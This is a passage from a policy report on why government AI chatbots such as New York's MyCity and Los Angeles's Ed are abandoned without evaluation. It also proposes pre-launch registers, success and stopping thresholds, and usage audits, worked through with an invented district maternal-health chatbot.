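The Office of Technology and Innovation, which ran the chatbot, reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have been able to answer. The chatbot failed to answer 23 of them, including one about who the mayor was.

The office rejected the audit's findings and disagreed with all seven of its recommendations. In its response, which the New York City Comptroller printed with the audit, the office claimed that the chatbot was over 95 percent accurate every week, that it made almost nothing up, and that only about 2.25 percent of responses drew negative feedback. The auditors recalculated the accuracy rate using the number of questions people had asked, and got between 84.8 and 92.7 percent for August 2025. They added that the office's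 rate left out answers the office itself had labelled "Room for Improvement".

The two sides were even further apart on feedback. According to the auditors, 71 percent of it was negative. Both percentages seem to rest on the same complaints:

- In July and August 2025, people asked the chatbot just over 2,200 questions.
- They rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively.
- 50 out of 70 is 71 percent, the auditors' figure.
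- 50 out of 2,200 is 2.3 percent, close to the office's figure.

The auditors correctly objected that the office was counting everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. But the auditors' own figure covers only people who gave a rating, and people with a complaint may be more likely to do so. Since about 97 percent of the questions went unrated, the true share of unsatisfactory answers could be anywhere from 2 to 99 percent. The office or the auditors could have narrowed this range by having independent reviewers grade a random sample of a few hundred answers.

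The same data suggest that few people used the chatbot. The 2,200 questions came to about 35 a day, in a city of more than eight million people. The audit does not include the number of people who asked them.

The office also complained that the auditors relied on isolated examples. This is partly fair, because the auditors did not report how many questions they had tried and acknowledged that their results could not be extrapolated. But the office was in a good position to publish better evidence. It reviewed the chatbot's responses weekly and said it ran adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke a system into errors. When the auditors asked about these tests, they received a one-page summary from 2023.

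Mayor Zohran Mamdani ended the chatbot as part of a search for budget savings, calling it "functionally unusable". His spokesperson told The Markup that a member of his transition team had read the 2024 press investigation and brought it to him. The auditors had recommended a thorough review to decide whether to continue, change or end MyCity as a whole, but the city closed the chatbot within about five weeks of the audit. Nobody has published an estimate of how many businesses acted on a wrong answer.

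### Dropping a weak prototype

The most convincing defence of these endings is that organisations should drop tools that do not work. A department that tries many ideas cheaply should expect most to fail, and stopping the weak ones sooner leaves more money for the others. If every cancelled prototype became a scandal, officials would either stop experimenting or keep bad tools running to avoid embarrassment. Chang had a low opinion of Ed, but he thought its collapse would discourage teachers from trying technology that could help their pupils.

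This defence works well for the British prototypes. Staff at a few sites tried A-cubed without entering claimants' personal details, and the department used what it learned in a later tool. No claimant seems to have lost a service they relied on. Dent criticised the department's secrecy but thought it was positive that it halted tools that did not perform as hoped. New York, by contrast, kept its chatbot for 22 months after reporters showed that it gave illegal advice.

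But the defence explains only why the department stopped, not why it published nothing. Outsiders have to trust that the tools were weak, and they cannot tell in what way. A-cubed might have given wrong answers, or good answers too slowly, or good answers that busy staff ignored. An employment service in another country building something similar would need to know which of these problems it had.

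The department could reasonably decide not to report on ideas that never left a small team, since writing up every failed experiment takes staff time and half-finished results can mislead. Those reasons are much weaker for tools that it chose to publicise. Someone had already written about Aigent and A-cubed for the public in November 2024, and a page on how many staff had tried them, what the test was and why they failed it would have taken little more work. Dent points out that answering freedom of information requests also takes time.

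The defence fits Ed badly. The district stopped using the chatbot because its supplier had run out of money. The district said that it had achieved its goal and wanted the chatbot back, and did not describe Ed as weak.

MyCity is somewhere in between. Closing an unreliable chatbot was sensible, but the city had called it a "beta", or test version, from early on, and officials told the auditors they had no plans to move it out of testing. The testing was therefore not preparing the city for a decision, which is what makes a test useful.

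### Comparison with e-government and mobile health

The table compares the three cases with the failure patterns from e-government and mobile health projects.

| Pattern | Ed | British prototypes | MyCity chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use fades or never starts | Unknown | Unknown | About 35 questions a day in summer 2025, with no count of users |
| The sponsor moves on | The supplier collapsed | No sign of this | A new mayor closed it |
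| The design does not fit the place | Some families lacked internet access, according to a parents' group | Unknown | Small changes in wording changed the answer |
| The deployer accepts an unfinished system | Yes, with the supplier's staff supervising it | No, they ended as trials | Yes, it stayed in "beta" |
| One group gains and another loses | Unknown | Unknown | Auditors suspected that people with limited English fared worse |
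| Nobody has to decide | The supplier's collapse forced the end | The department decided, on grounds it did not publish | True until the budget gap |
| Nobody publishes the result | True | True | The city published none, but reporters and auditors did |

Only the last pattern clearly applies to all three deployers, and it is why many of the other cells are blank or nearly blank. Few people used the South African kiosks, but the evidence does not show that the same was true of Ed.

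People could see that the South African kiosks were out of date, and stopped using them. The MyCity chatbot confidently gave wrong legal advice, and a shopkeeper who did not already know the law had no way to notice. Complaints and falling use are therefore less reliable warnings for a chatbot than for a kiosk, so somebody who knows the right answers has to check what the chatbot tells users.

A supplier's failure can also end a service quickly. Los Angeles depended on AllHere's employees to supervise its chatbot, Ed, every day, so Ed could not run for even a week without them. Johannesburg's council, by contrast, built its internal website mainly on technology it already owned.

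Los Angeles had an earlier failure with school technology. In 2013, the district announced that it would give every pupil an iPad. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) describes a slow rollout, low use in classrooms and too little training for teachers. The FBI investigated how the district had awarded the contracts and closed the case without charges. Some of the advice that experts gave after Ed, such as testing a tool with a small group first, would also have applied to the iPads.

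Four days after Ed went offline, the school board voted to build another AI-powered website to help parents examine school budgets. Tanya Ortiz Franklin, a board member who proposed it, told Chapman that the district could apply what it had learned from its AI suppliers. It may have done so, but parents and other districts cannot check without the task force's findings. A halt on new projects, like Uganda's, would have delayed the budget website but would not have made the district finish its review of Ed.

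## Why evaluation is skipped and what counts of abandoned systems show

One explanation for the missing evaluations of Ed, the British prototypes and the MyCity chatbot is that the people in charge had little to gain from publishing any. On this account, they get credit at launch, their grants pay for building a service but not for running or measuring it, a bad result would lose them support, and no rule makes them report that a service has ended. All four claims are plausible, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

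### Incentives against evaluation

According to an article in Boston Review, aid agencies and education ministries reward staff for getting programmes running, and for a long time they judged performance mainly by the number of projects launched and the money spent. The article is about aid in general, but governments often present their AI work in the same way. New Zealand's government counted 545 uses of AI across 59 organisations in its latest *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*, up from 272 in the previous survey, and took the increase as a sign of momentum. The total would be the same whether agencies had added 273 uses and ended none, or added 373 and ended 100.

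Researchers may have similar incentives. *Operationalizing AI for Good* (Abilov, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked at the 12 papers that a 2021 conference accepted for its theme on language technology for social good. Only one mentioned deployment. The other 11 teams may have had nothing in use to report, so this is weak evidence about motives. Showing that credit depends on launches would take something like comparing the careers of officials who launched services with those of officials who evaluated them.

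There is better evidence that money and expertise run out after a system is built. In *Becoming Good at AI for Good*, Kshirsagar, Robinson and colleagues (2021) describe their Microsoft team's work with charities and public bodies. The projects were typically short-term or phased, and upkeep afterwards depended on the partner's own technical staff. *From pilot to policy* (2026), an opinion article on AI in developing countries' health systems, describes tools in Kenya and Rwanda that detected tuberculosis well, but hospitals struggled to pay for subscriptions and data storage once donor funding ended. The article does not count how often this happens.

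Abilov and colleagues built a model to help Insecurity Insight, a small humanitarian organisation, find news reports of violence that affects aid work. In tests before launch, the model scored 0.68 out of 1 at identifying English articles about food security. In use, it scored 0.01, and the team traced the problem to unclear instructions for the people labelling articles. The model's precision at finding relevant articles (the share of its picks that reviewers confirmed) had improved, but it fell in the last month of data. The team found both problems only because it was still measuring four months after launch, and Insecurity Insight had few engineers to do this itself.

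*It pays to be ignorant* (Pritchett, 2002) uses a model to explain why governments run so few rigorous evaluations. In the model, advocates of a programme invest too little in finding out its effects because a credible estimate could weaken their case for funding.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a ministry is willing to renew a programme on the strength of its launch, and the sponsor thinks a trial would have a 60 percent chance of finding a benefit. Running the trial would give the sponsor a 40 percent chance of losing a budget that was otherwise safe, and a good result would bring no extra money. If the ministry instead renewed only programmes with good trial results, the sponsor would want the trial, because it would have a 60 percent chance of renewal with one and none without.

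A model like this shows that the motive makes sense, but not how common it is. Some sponsors do risk an evaluation. Penda Health, for example, tested AI Consult in a randomised trial, and the researchers published their finding that patients did not do detectably better.

The lack of any duty to report is easiest to document. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed 36 of its members for *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). Half said that evidence of potential savings informed their decisions to adopt AI, but only ten reported any measurement of its impact in government. Eleven audited systems after deployment, and six had an open register of algorithms. The count of ten may overstate how much governments measure, because a country could be included for measuring a single use. The survey covers government practice rather than legal requirements, so it supports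 the claim about duties only indirectly.

For *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*, the OECD tried to follow up AI projects from its own earlier publications, but found few updated reports on how pilots had turned out. Its researchers mostly had to check whether a public tool still worked, or look for press releases and news stories. A parent or patient without the OECD's direct contacts in these governments has little chance of finding out what happened to a pilot.

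### When deployers cannot evaluate

Some deployers may want to evaluate a service but lack the means, so incentives are not the only explanation. The OECD lists skills gaps and difficulty in demonstrating results among the problems common to all areas of government. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), a study of why organisations give up on AI systems, describes an Italian algorithm for moving teachers between posts. It was abandoned because the people responsible lacked the expertise to build it well and nobody could evaluate it.

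Other endings go unrecorded because nobody made a formal decision. Most of the practitioners Chappidi and Singh surveyed reported no set process for deciding whether to go ahead with an AI system. The reason a record is missing matters for policy, because a duty to publish would change the behaviour of a department that is hiding a bad result, but a department without analysts would also need money and staff.

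Some systems stall before there is much to evaluate. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026), by three staff at the Philippine education department's AI research centre, describes two projects in a large national school system. One estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs so that schools can refer children who may need help. The team collected data and built an early model within two months. Extending data collection to more schools took over six more months because the team had to negotiate approval and access at each site. The school calendar also limited when the team could collect data.

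The other system analyses recordings of children reading and speaking to find those at risk of falling behind. It replaced an earlier idea that the team dropped because the data it needed did not exist. Before any wider use, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, safeguards against stigma, and a formal process for referring children to qualified staff.

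Both projects got as far as limited use, the first in about a dozen schools. Legara and colleagues drew five conditions from them for judging whether an institution is ready for a particular system:

- Approvals, training and timing fit the way the institution works.
- It can get representative data from the people the system will serve.
- Qualified staff can review the output, overrule it and act on it.
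- There is money for maintenance after the pilot.
- The legal basis, consent and complaints procedures are settled.

An institution can fail one of these for one system and pass it for another. Legara and colleagues do not add the results into a single score, because a missing legal basis may rule out a system while a shortage of trained operators may only limit it to a pilot. This avoids a weakness of Heeks's design–reality gap, in which six good scores can hide a fatal one.

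The five conditions have not been tested as predictors. They come from two cases, both written up by employees of the institution involved. Money was not the main obstacle in either case, so the argument that pilots stop when the grant ends does not explain these delays. The delays were not clearly a failure either, because screening children without anyone to refer them to would have done little good, and a trial would probably have found no benefit even if the model was accurate.

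### Abandonment in an incident database and a survey

Chappidi and Singh provide the most recent count of abandoned AI systems. One of their two sources was the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field describing how the organisation responded for 13 words such as "termination", "scrapped" and "withdrawal", and got 143 matches. After removing 52 that did not involve AI or had not really ended, they had 91 cases from 2016 to 2025.

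In 77 of the 91 cases (85 percent), the organisation abandoned the system after deployment. About 5 percent ended at the proposal stage and another 5 percent at the pilot stage.

The other source was an anonymous survey of 28 practitioners recruited through professional networks. The respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that had continued although they thought the systems should have been stopped. Only one of the 12, a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, was abandoned at the deployment stage.

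The two sources give almost opposite accounts of why systems end. A case can have several reasons.

| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or privacy | 81 (89 percent) | 3 (18 percent) |
| Resource constraints, such as cost or expertise | 4 (4 percent) | 9 (53 percent) |

The survey column includes the five systems that continued. Among the 12 that ended, resources were a reason in six and ethical concerns in three. With so few cases, one or two different answers would change the percentages noticeably.

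Much of the disagreement comes from selection bias, the distortion caused by how cases get into each source. An incident database collects systems that caused public controversy, so a tool dropped for lack of money will rarely appear. As an invented example, suppose organisations abandon 900 systems for lack of money and 100 because of harm, and journalists report 2 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second. The database would then hold 18 cases about money and 60 about harm, so harm would account for 77 percent of its entries but only 10 percent of actual endings.

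The reasons reported for abandoning a system also depend on who reports them. The database relies on outsiders, who can see public complaints but not internal budget discussions. Critics of Alpaca, a Stanford language model, worried about misinformation, but the university's spokesperson gave only the cost of maintenance as a reason for taking it down. Either or both could have led to its removal. Practitioners can see inside their organisations, but those who volunteer for a survey may be more willing to discuss a tight budget than a system that treated people unfairly. Most of their abandoned projects also never reached the public, so the public had no chance to object.

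Both sources may be accurate about the endings they cover. Systems in public use probably end more often after complaints, and systems still in development more often for practical reasons. But a funder can't use either source to estimate how often publicised chatbots disappear because their grants ran out. These chatbots are already public and their endings aren't controversial, so neither source covers them.

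Abandonment is also not always permanent. Chappidi and Singh excluded some systems that had only paused or moved. For example, Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. Many survey respondents expected their organisations to resume projects they had dropped, for instance when staff had more time.

### An earlier count of cancelled public systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from the Data Justice Lab, found 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The researchers asked experts in each country for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020, before generative chatbots reached public services.

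Of the 61, public bodies cancelled 31 after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums, mostly on police use of facial recognition, where the agency may never have used the technology. Excluding these, 72 percent of cancellations (31 of 43) came after the system was in use.

The most common reason, in 31 of the 61 cases, was the government's own doubt about whether the system worked. Protest or criticism from civil society was a reason in 26, press investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. Ethical objections look less dominant here than in the incident database, partly because Redden and colleagues recorded a government's concerns about fairness and privacy separately from criticism by outsiders, while Chappidi and Singh put all ethical concerns, whoever raised them, in one category.

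Doubts about a system's effectiveness imply that someone had formed a view of its results, but not that they had run or published an evaluation. Outside pressure was also common. Of the 31 systems that ended after going into use, 17 had attracted critical or investigative press coverage, and 18 ended because of government review or legal challenge.

Policing and law accounted for 32 of the 61 systems, education for four and health for one. Health services may have cancelled fewer systems, or had fewer to cancel. They may also have ended theirs more quietly, since a disappointing health chatbot is less likely than a police algorithm to be challenged in court. Redden and colleagues warned that their list might be incomplete, and that patterns are hard to establish without registers of the systems in use. The 61 cases also can't be used to calculate a cancellation rate, because nobody knows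 how many systems governments had started.

### Registers of AI in government

A register of systems should provide that missing total. *AI in the European public sector*, by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, describes an early inventory of 686 cases. Of these, 38 percent were in operation, 30 percent were pilots, 25 percent were in development and 3 percent were planned. Only 4 percent, about 27 cases, were no longer in use. The Centre collected the cases from national repositories, research, news articles and a survey, and noted that they were not statistically representative.

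The work continued as *Public Sector Tech Watch latest dataset of selected cases* (2023), which the Centre keeps adding to. When the OECD looked at the dataset, it had nearly 1,500 AI cases, of which 58 percent were planned, in development or in pilots. Those three groups also made up 58 percent of the early inventory, although the Commission saw the implemented share rise in its latest data collections.

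The dataset had 1,805 AI cases by March 2026, according to Arias Sierra's *Artificial Intelligence in European Public Administration*, which analysed a downloaded copy. Each record has fields for status, start year and end year, so researchers can look for cases that have ended. But some end years are only planned, since they run as late as 2030. Just over half of the cases (918) are marked as improving public service. None of the dataset's 56 columns records whether anybody evaluated the service, so a reader cannot tell whether an improvement was measured or only hoped for.

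Every such list includes only what its compilers can find. In *AI projects in the public sector*, Aimi and Giaccardi (2026) counted 1,765 projects worldwide by monitoring news, searching government portals and cross-checking with the Joint Research Centre's data, so they would have missed projects that left no public trace. The OECD suspects that the same limitation explains why 70 percent of the cases in a Latin American database are in operation, a far higher share than in Europe. Researchers built that database from public information, and governments publicise working systems more than plans and pilots.

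### Why one day's reading misses endings

Even an accurate register can make closures look rare. In an invented example, a government launches 20 AI services every 1 January from 2021 to 2025, 100 in all. Half of each year's services close that 30 September, and the other half keep running.

A researcher compiles a register on 30 June 2025. By then, 40 services have closed, ten from each of the first four years. The researcher finds all of the other 60, which are still running and have working websites, but finds just five of the closed ones, which have left only old news reports.

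| | Services | Closed | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The register on 30 June 2025 | 65 | 5 | 8 percent |
| What had really happened by that day | 100 | 40 | 40 percent |
| What had happened by 1 October 2025 | 100 | 50 | 50 percent |

The register leaves out 35 services that ended before anyone looked, and short-lived services are the most likely to be missed. It also counts as running ten services that will close within three months. If nobody updates it, it will still show 8 percent a year later. The OECD found that many real inventories are snapshots like this, and that governments often fail to update them.

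The example shows that the closure rate on a register can be 4 percent when the true rate is far higher, though it does not prove that this is the case in Europe. To find the real rate, a researcher would have to list every service at launch and check later what happened to each.

### Why "95 percent of AI pilots fail" is not a base rate

A base rate is the share of similar past cases that had a given outcome, and planners use it as a starting point for predicting the outcome of a new case. People cite several failure rates for AI as if they could serve as base rates. The highest is that 95 percent of pilots fail. Nortal, a technology company that works with governments, says in *What 4,372 AI use cases reveal about moving beyond pilots* that over 70 percent of public-sector AI projects never get beyond the pilot stage. The OECD repeats an estimate that more than 80 percent of AI projects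 fail, twice the rate for other projects.

These failure rates do not measure the same thing. If 80 percent is double the ordinary rate, about 40 percent of other projects fail. Heeks's figure for e-government projects in developing countries was 85 percent, but it included partial failures.

The two school projects show how much the count depends on the definition. They would add to Nortal's 70 percent because they had not moved beyond a limited pilot, but they would not appear in a count of abandoned projects because nobody had abandoned them. Whether they helped any children is unknown. A-cubed would count as a failed pilot even if Britain's welfare department was right to stop it.

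Projects that have not moved beyond the pilot stage also include new ones, such as a pilot that began last month. The European figures could therefore be misread as showing that 58 percent of government AI projects "fail to reach implementation", although many of them may be new.

A wrong base rate leads to bad decisions. A funder who believed the 95 percent figure might reject a sound proposal, or mistake a poor record for a good one, because a supplier with one success in ten pilots could claim to do twice as well as the average. A funder would do better to ask what happened to every service a deployer launched in a given year, judged by a test of success that the deployer set before it knew the results.

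## Before launch, register the deployment and set the test it must pass

To follow every service from its launch, an outsider needs a list that somebody made at the time and a test of success that nobody wrote after seeing the results. A deployer can supply both in one public register entry, completed before the first user arrives. The work has eight steps:

1. Enter the service in a public register.
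2. Name one accountable owner.
3. Write the promise in measurable form.
4. Record the situation before launch.
5. Set thresholds for success and for stopping.
6. Reserve money for evaluation.
7. Secure the right to the usage records.
8. Fix the end date.

In an invented example, a district health office plans to offer 100,000 pregnant women a service called the district chatbot, which answers questions about pregnancy by text message. It will run for 18 months and cost $600,000. The office hopes that more women will attend four antenatal check-ups, where a midwife can find problems before the birth.

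*A Catalogue of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Use by South African Policymakers* (Manicom, Muzondidya and Chikunichawa, 2026) includes two similar services. South Africa's MomConnect has registered over five million mothers since 2014, and PROMPTS answers women's questions by SMS in Kenya, Eswatini and Ghana. The catalogue has columns for status, start year and end year, but it gives no status for MomConnect and no start year for PROMPTS.

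### Enter the service in a public register

Entries in Britain's register follow the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023). Under its guidance, deployers write a short description for the general public, then give details of the owner, supplier, expected benefit, data and risks. Most teams need three to five hours to write an entry once they have the facts.

Registration works best before launch. A deployer that registers later can tailor its promise to the early results, or may never register a service that closes quickly. Britain publishes an entry only when a tool is in a pilot or in full use, and sometimes much later. Parlex, which helps civil servants search parliamentary debates, launched in January 2025, and its entry appeared on 16 December. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reported that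 by early May 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had closed Parlex and three other tools from the same publicised suite. The minister responsible, Ian Murray, said newer, widely available products had overtaken several of them.

The British register can show that a deployment has ended. Its search page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, lets readers filter entries by phase, including "Retired". But the guidance says only that teams "can" ask for an update when a tool is no longer in use.

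One of the four closed tools was Redbox, an AI assistant for civil servants. Its builders retired it in December 2025, according to *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026). In February 2026, the register entry, DSIT's *Redbox*, still listed it as "Beta/Pilot" with 2,000 users. On the builders' own website, however, *Building better government* marks Redbox "Retired", reports over 6,000 users, and explains that departments had gained access to commercial assistants such as Copilot and Gemini. DSIT's *Parlex* entry also still read "Beta/Pilot" on 20 May 2026, although that was only about two weeks after news of the closure.

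Britain's register had 125 entries in April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, and 155 in November, according to GOV.UK's technical page *Document type*. Departments met a commitment to record every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025, but the commitment excluded the public bodies attached to them. The share of all relevant tools that the 155 entries cover is unknown. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) records Murray telling parliament in February 2026 that no single mandated mechanism counts the AI tools in use.

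He also said that a team must commit to publishing an entry before it receives money for a tool. This is a good time to apply pressure, but the official guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), is less strict. Only some spending requests have to address the commitment, and a team that answers "no" must explain why but is not automatically rejected.

The Dutch government's *Algorithm Register* is much larger, with 1,424 entries in May 2026. Each entry gives the algorithm's status and has a field for an impact assessment. Of the ten entries that public bodies had changed most recently, nine were for algorithms in use and one was for an algorithm in development. Seven had no impact assessment filled in, including one for a high-risk AI system used in recruitment.

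A large register can still be incomplete. In December 2023, all Dutch ministries promised that the register would be fully up to date in 2025, according to Open State Foundation's *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024). In 2025, after members of parliament had complained of slow progress, the government reported a narrower promise to register high-risk systems by the end of that year. It told parliament that the tax authority had dealt with 39 of its 84 "impactful" algorithms, which produced 35 entries because the authority grouped some together. The agency that pays benefits was not due to finish until 2026.

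Researchers and officials compile other registers themselves. These registers do not depend on deployers' cooperation, but they can go out of date. The Joint Research Centre lists its European dataset as updated monthly, but according to its catalogue page, the dataset was last changed in April 2024 and its coverage stops at the end of 2023.

The most useful status field is in a Latin American register at Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, described in *Transparencia algorítmica en los Estados* (Gutiérrez, 2026). Of the register's 929 AI systems, 721 were running, 79 were in pilots, 53 were pilots that had never expanded, 26 were suspended and 50 were discontinued. Because pilots that never expanded have their own category, the register can be used to measure the "pilotitis" that Uganda's health ministry tried to stop.

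| Register | Who fills it in | Size | How it shows an ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Deployers | 155 entries, November 2026 | A "Retired" phase, if the team asks for an update |
| Netherlands | Deployers | 1,424 entries, May 2026 | A status field |
| European Union | Researchers and officials | 1,805 AI cases, March 2026 | Status and end year, sometimes only a planned one |
| Latin America | University researchers | 929 AI systems, 2026 | Separate statuses for pilots that never expanded, suspended systems and discontinued systems |

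Gutiérrez counted 83 public registers of algorithms worldwide, of which 75 were active. The most common fields cover a system's name, purpose, owner, data and status. He found little information about costs, procurement, audits, results or impact. A deployer can therefore comply fully with most registers without stating what would count as failure.

Someone also has to check the register for missing entries. In *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026), Chile's transparency council (Consejo para la Transparencia) checked how much central government agencies disclose about automated systems that influence access to subsidies, benefits and services. The district office could ask its own auditor to compare the register with its contracts once a year.

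### Name an owner and write a measurable promise

The owner has to explain the results and recommend whether to continue. The British guidance is to give the owner's job title, ideally that of someone accountable for how people use the tool and not only for its technical delivery. A job title stays valid if the service's champion resigns. Redbox's entry lists the Head of AI Engineering, which sounds closer to building the tool than to the work it was meant to improve. The district chatbot's owner is the health office's head of maternal health, who is responsible for women's care whether or not the software works.

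A promise such as "support mothers" is too vague to test. Redbox's entry promises "improved efficiency" without giving an amount. According to Parlex's entry, the tool cuts research time "from hours to minutes", which an evaluator could check by timing people at work. The district office promises that 45 percent of users will attend at least four antenatal visits, compared with 40 percent of women in the district now.

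It also has to define who counts as a user. The office counts any woman who sends at least one message. If it left this undefined, it could later count only its most committed users.

The promise also needs a target number of users, because a five-point gain in attendance achieves little if few women use the chatbot. If 5,000 women used it and attendance among them rose from 40 to 45 percent, 250 more women would reach four visits, at a cost of $2,400 each. With 30,000 users, 1,500 more women would reach four visits, at $400 each. The office sets a target of 30,000 users.

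### Record the situation before launch

Without a record of the starting point, the office could not tell whether 45 percent was an improvement. If it waited until later to work it out, clinics might have lost the old records or changed how they count visits. The office therefore takes the 40 percent from the clinic registers for the year before launch, and commits to using the same registers and the same definition of a visit afterwards.

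The British form comes closest to this with its "previous process" field. In *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1* (2021), an earlier version with a full list of fields, the field is optional and takes a description, so a deployer can complete it without giving any figures. Parlex's entry describes how staff used to read and summarise parliamentary records by hand, but not how long this took.

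Comparing attendance with its starting point is not enough, since attendance might rise to 45 percent because the district hired more midwives. Before launch, the office therefore also chooses a group of similar women to whom it will not offer the chatbot.

### Set thresholds for success and for stopping

A useful threshold has a measure, a number and a consequence. The British guidance gives a good example, in which a fictional council allocates school places by algorithm. The council measures whether children's chances of getting a school they prefer are independent of sex and religion. If the score is not above 0.85, the council reconfigures the model. But the council includes this threshold voluntarily, under "model performance", because no field requires one.

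New York City and its auditors disagreed about the accuracy of the city's MyCity chatbot, but no one had specified beforehand which score would be good enough or what the city would do if the chatbot scored lower.

For attendance, the district office decides that the owner may propose renewal if at least 45 percent of users reach four visits. If fewer than 42 percent do, the chatbot will close. Between these figures, the owner may recommend renewal or closure but must publish the reasons, so that missing the target by one point does not by itself close the service.

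For a faster test of safety, midwives will read a random sample of 500 answers each month, and the office will pause the chatbot if more than five are unsafe. This rule would trigger a pause in about 93 percent of months if one in 50 of all the chatbot's answers were unsafe, and in about 4 percent of months if only one in 200 were. Pauses at the lower rate would be false alarms, and the chance of at least one over 18 months would be about 53 percent. The office will therefore check more closely after a pause and close the chatbot only if the check confirms the problem.

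Setting thresholds early is risky because the office may later learn that it chose a bad measure, or the supplier may replace the model. The office should be able to change a threshold, giving its reasons, before anyone has seen the results that threshold applies to. Britain keeps earlier dated versions of each entry in a public archive, which would let readers see such changes.

A deployer might also choose a target it is sure to reach, such as 41 percent, so the funder should approve the thresholds before it releases any money.

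### Reserve the money, the records and the end date

Pritchett's model explains why a sponsor might prefer no evaluation, and a sponsor who controls the whole budget can spend the evaluation money on other things. The district office therefore sets aside $60,000 for evaluation, a tenth of the total, and the funder holds it until the evaluators have done their work. The right share depends on the service. The office can use the Center for Global Development's "minimum viable evaluations", the most basic checks at each of its four levels of evaluation, to decide what the money must cover at a minimum.

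The contract has to give the office a right to the usage records, or the supplier can withhold them. Britain's guidance encourages teams to ask suppliers for missing information and to reassure those worried about intellectual property. This may work while the team and the supplier are on good terms, but a request is much weaker than a contract clause when the supplier is failing or the results are embarrassing. The British form has a field for the supplier's access to government data, but none for the government's access to the supplier's records.

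The district office requires a copy of the records every month in a format that its own staff can open. The copy identifies each woman by a code instead of her name, and lists her clinic and the dates and number of her messages. The supplier must send it until the service closes, which limits what the office would lose if the company collapsed. The office stores the text of the messages separately, because women may describe symptoms or family problems that most staff don't need to read about.

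The end date has to leave enough time for results. A woman who joins in the third month of pregnancy gives birth about six months later, and the office can't know whether she made four visits until then. The office wants to publish its decision 15 months after launch, so it will judge attendance among women who join in the first eight months. It will stop offering the service after 18 months unless it has decided to renew.

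### The district chatbot's entry

The last column of the table gives the closest field in the British standard.

| Item | District chatbot | Closest British field |
|---|---|---|
| Service | A chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy by text message | Description |
| Status | Launch planned for 1 January 2027 | Phase |
| Deployer and supplier | The district health office; a private company runs the software | Organisation; external supplier |
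| Owner | Head of maternal health | Senior responsible owner |
| Scale | The office offers it to 100,000 pregnant women | Frequency and scale of usage |
| Cost | $600,000 over 18 months | None |
| Promise | 45 percent of users attend at least four antenatal visits; a user is a woman who sends at least one message | Benefit |
| Situation before launch | 40 percent of women in the district attended four visits, according to clinic registers | Previous process |
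| Comparison group | Similar women to whom the office does not offer the chatbot | None |
| Use | Target: 30,000 users, with 40 percent still active after 30 days. Stop if there are fewer than 10,000, or if fewer than 20 percent are still active | None |
| Attendance | Renewal possible from 45 percent; closure below 42 percent; published reasons in between | None |
| Safety | Pause if more than five of 500 sampled answers in a month are unsafe | None |
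| Evaluation money | $60,000, held by the funder | None |
| Usage records | Monthly copy to the office until the service closes | None |
| Decision | Results and decision published by 31 March 2028 | None |
| End date | 30 June 2028, unless renewed | None |

The owner must also update the entry within 30 days of any pause, change of supplier or closure. If the chatbot closes, the entry stays in the register with the actual end date and the reason.

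## Auditing how many people use it

The register entry for the district chatbot sets a target of 30,000 users, with 40 percent of them still active after 30 days. To find out whether the chatbot met this target, the office needs a usage audit, which is an independent check of the system's records to see how many people use it, how often, and who they are. An audit should cost much less than a study of women's health, and it can make that study unnecessary, because a chatbot that hardly anyone uses cannot have done much for antenatal care. Los Angeles never released such a count of Ed's users.

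### How an audit works

Before launch, the deployer lists the events that the software will log. *Chat-Based Decision Support System for the Maternal Health Journey in Assam, India* describes a typical sequence. A woman clicks on an advertisement or scans a QR code at a clinic, accepts the terms, gives some basic details and subscribes by entering her due date. The chatbot then sends her weekly tips. The log should record each step with its date and keep the messages a woman sends separate from those she receives, so that a woman who ignores every tip for months does not look like a regular user.

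The auditor then counts people instead of accounts. Suppose that in February 2028, shortly before the decision on renewal, the supplier's dashboard for the district chatbot shows 27,000 accounts. The auditor goes through the records and finds:

- 4,500 accounts whose owners registered but never sent a message
- 500 accounts that belong to staff or testers
- 3,000 duplicate accounts, which women opened after changing their phone number
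- 1,000 women without an account, who wrote from a relative's phone

Removing the silent, staff and duplicate accounts leaves 19,000 women, and adding those who borrowed a phone brings the total to 20,000. The auditor can do this only because the chatbot asks each woman for her antenatal card number, and her code in the records comes from that number. The Center for Global Development recommends tying every logged event to a unique user ID. A phone number is convenient but unreliable as an ID where people share phones and replace SIM cards.

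The audit needs separate figures for registration, first use and repeated use. The office offered the chatbot to 100,000 women and 20,000 sent at least one message, so activation is 20 percent. Of those who did, 6,000 wrote again between 31 and 60 days after their first message, so retention is 30 percent. Both figures are below the office's targets but above its thresholds for stopping. The auditor has to state the time window because definitions of retention vary. The Center for Global Development's brief describes retention simply as repeated use, which would include a woman who sent three messages in one afternoon and never came back.

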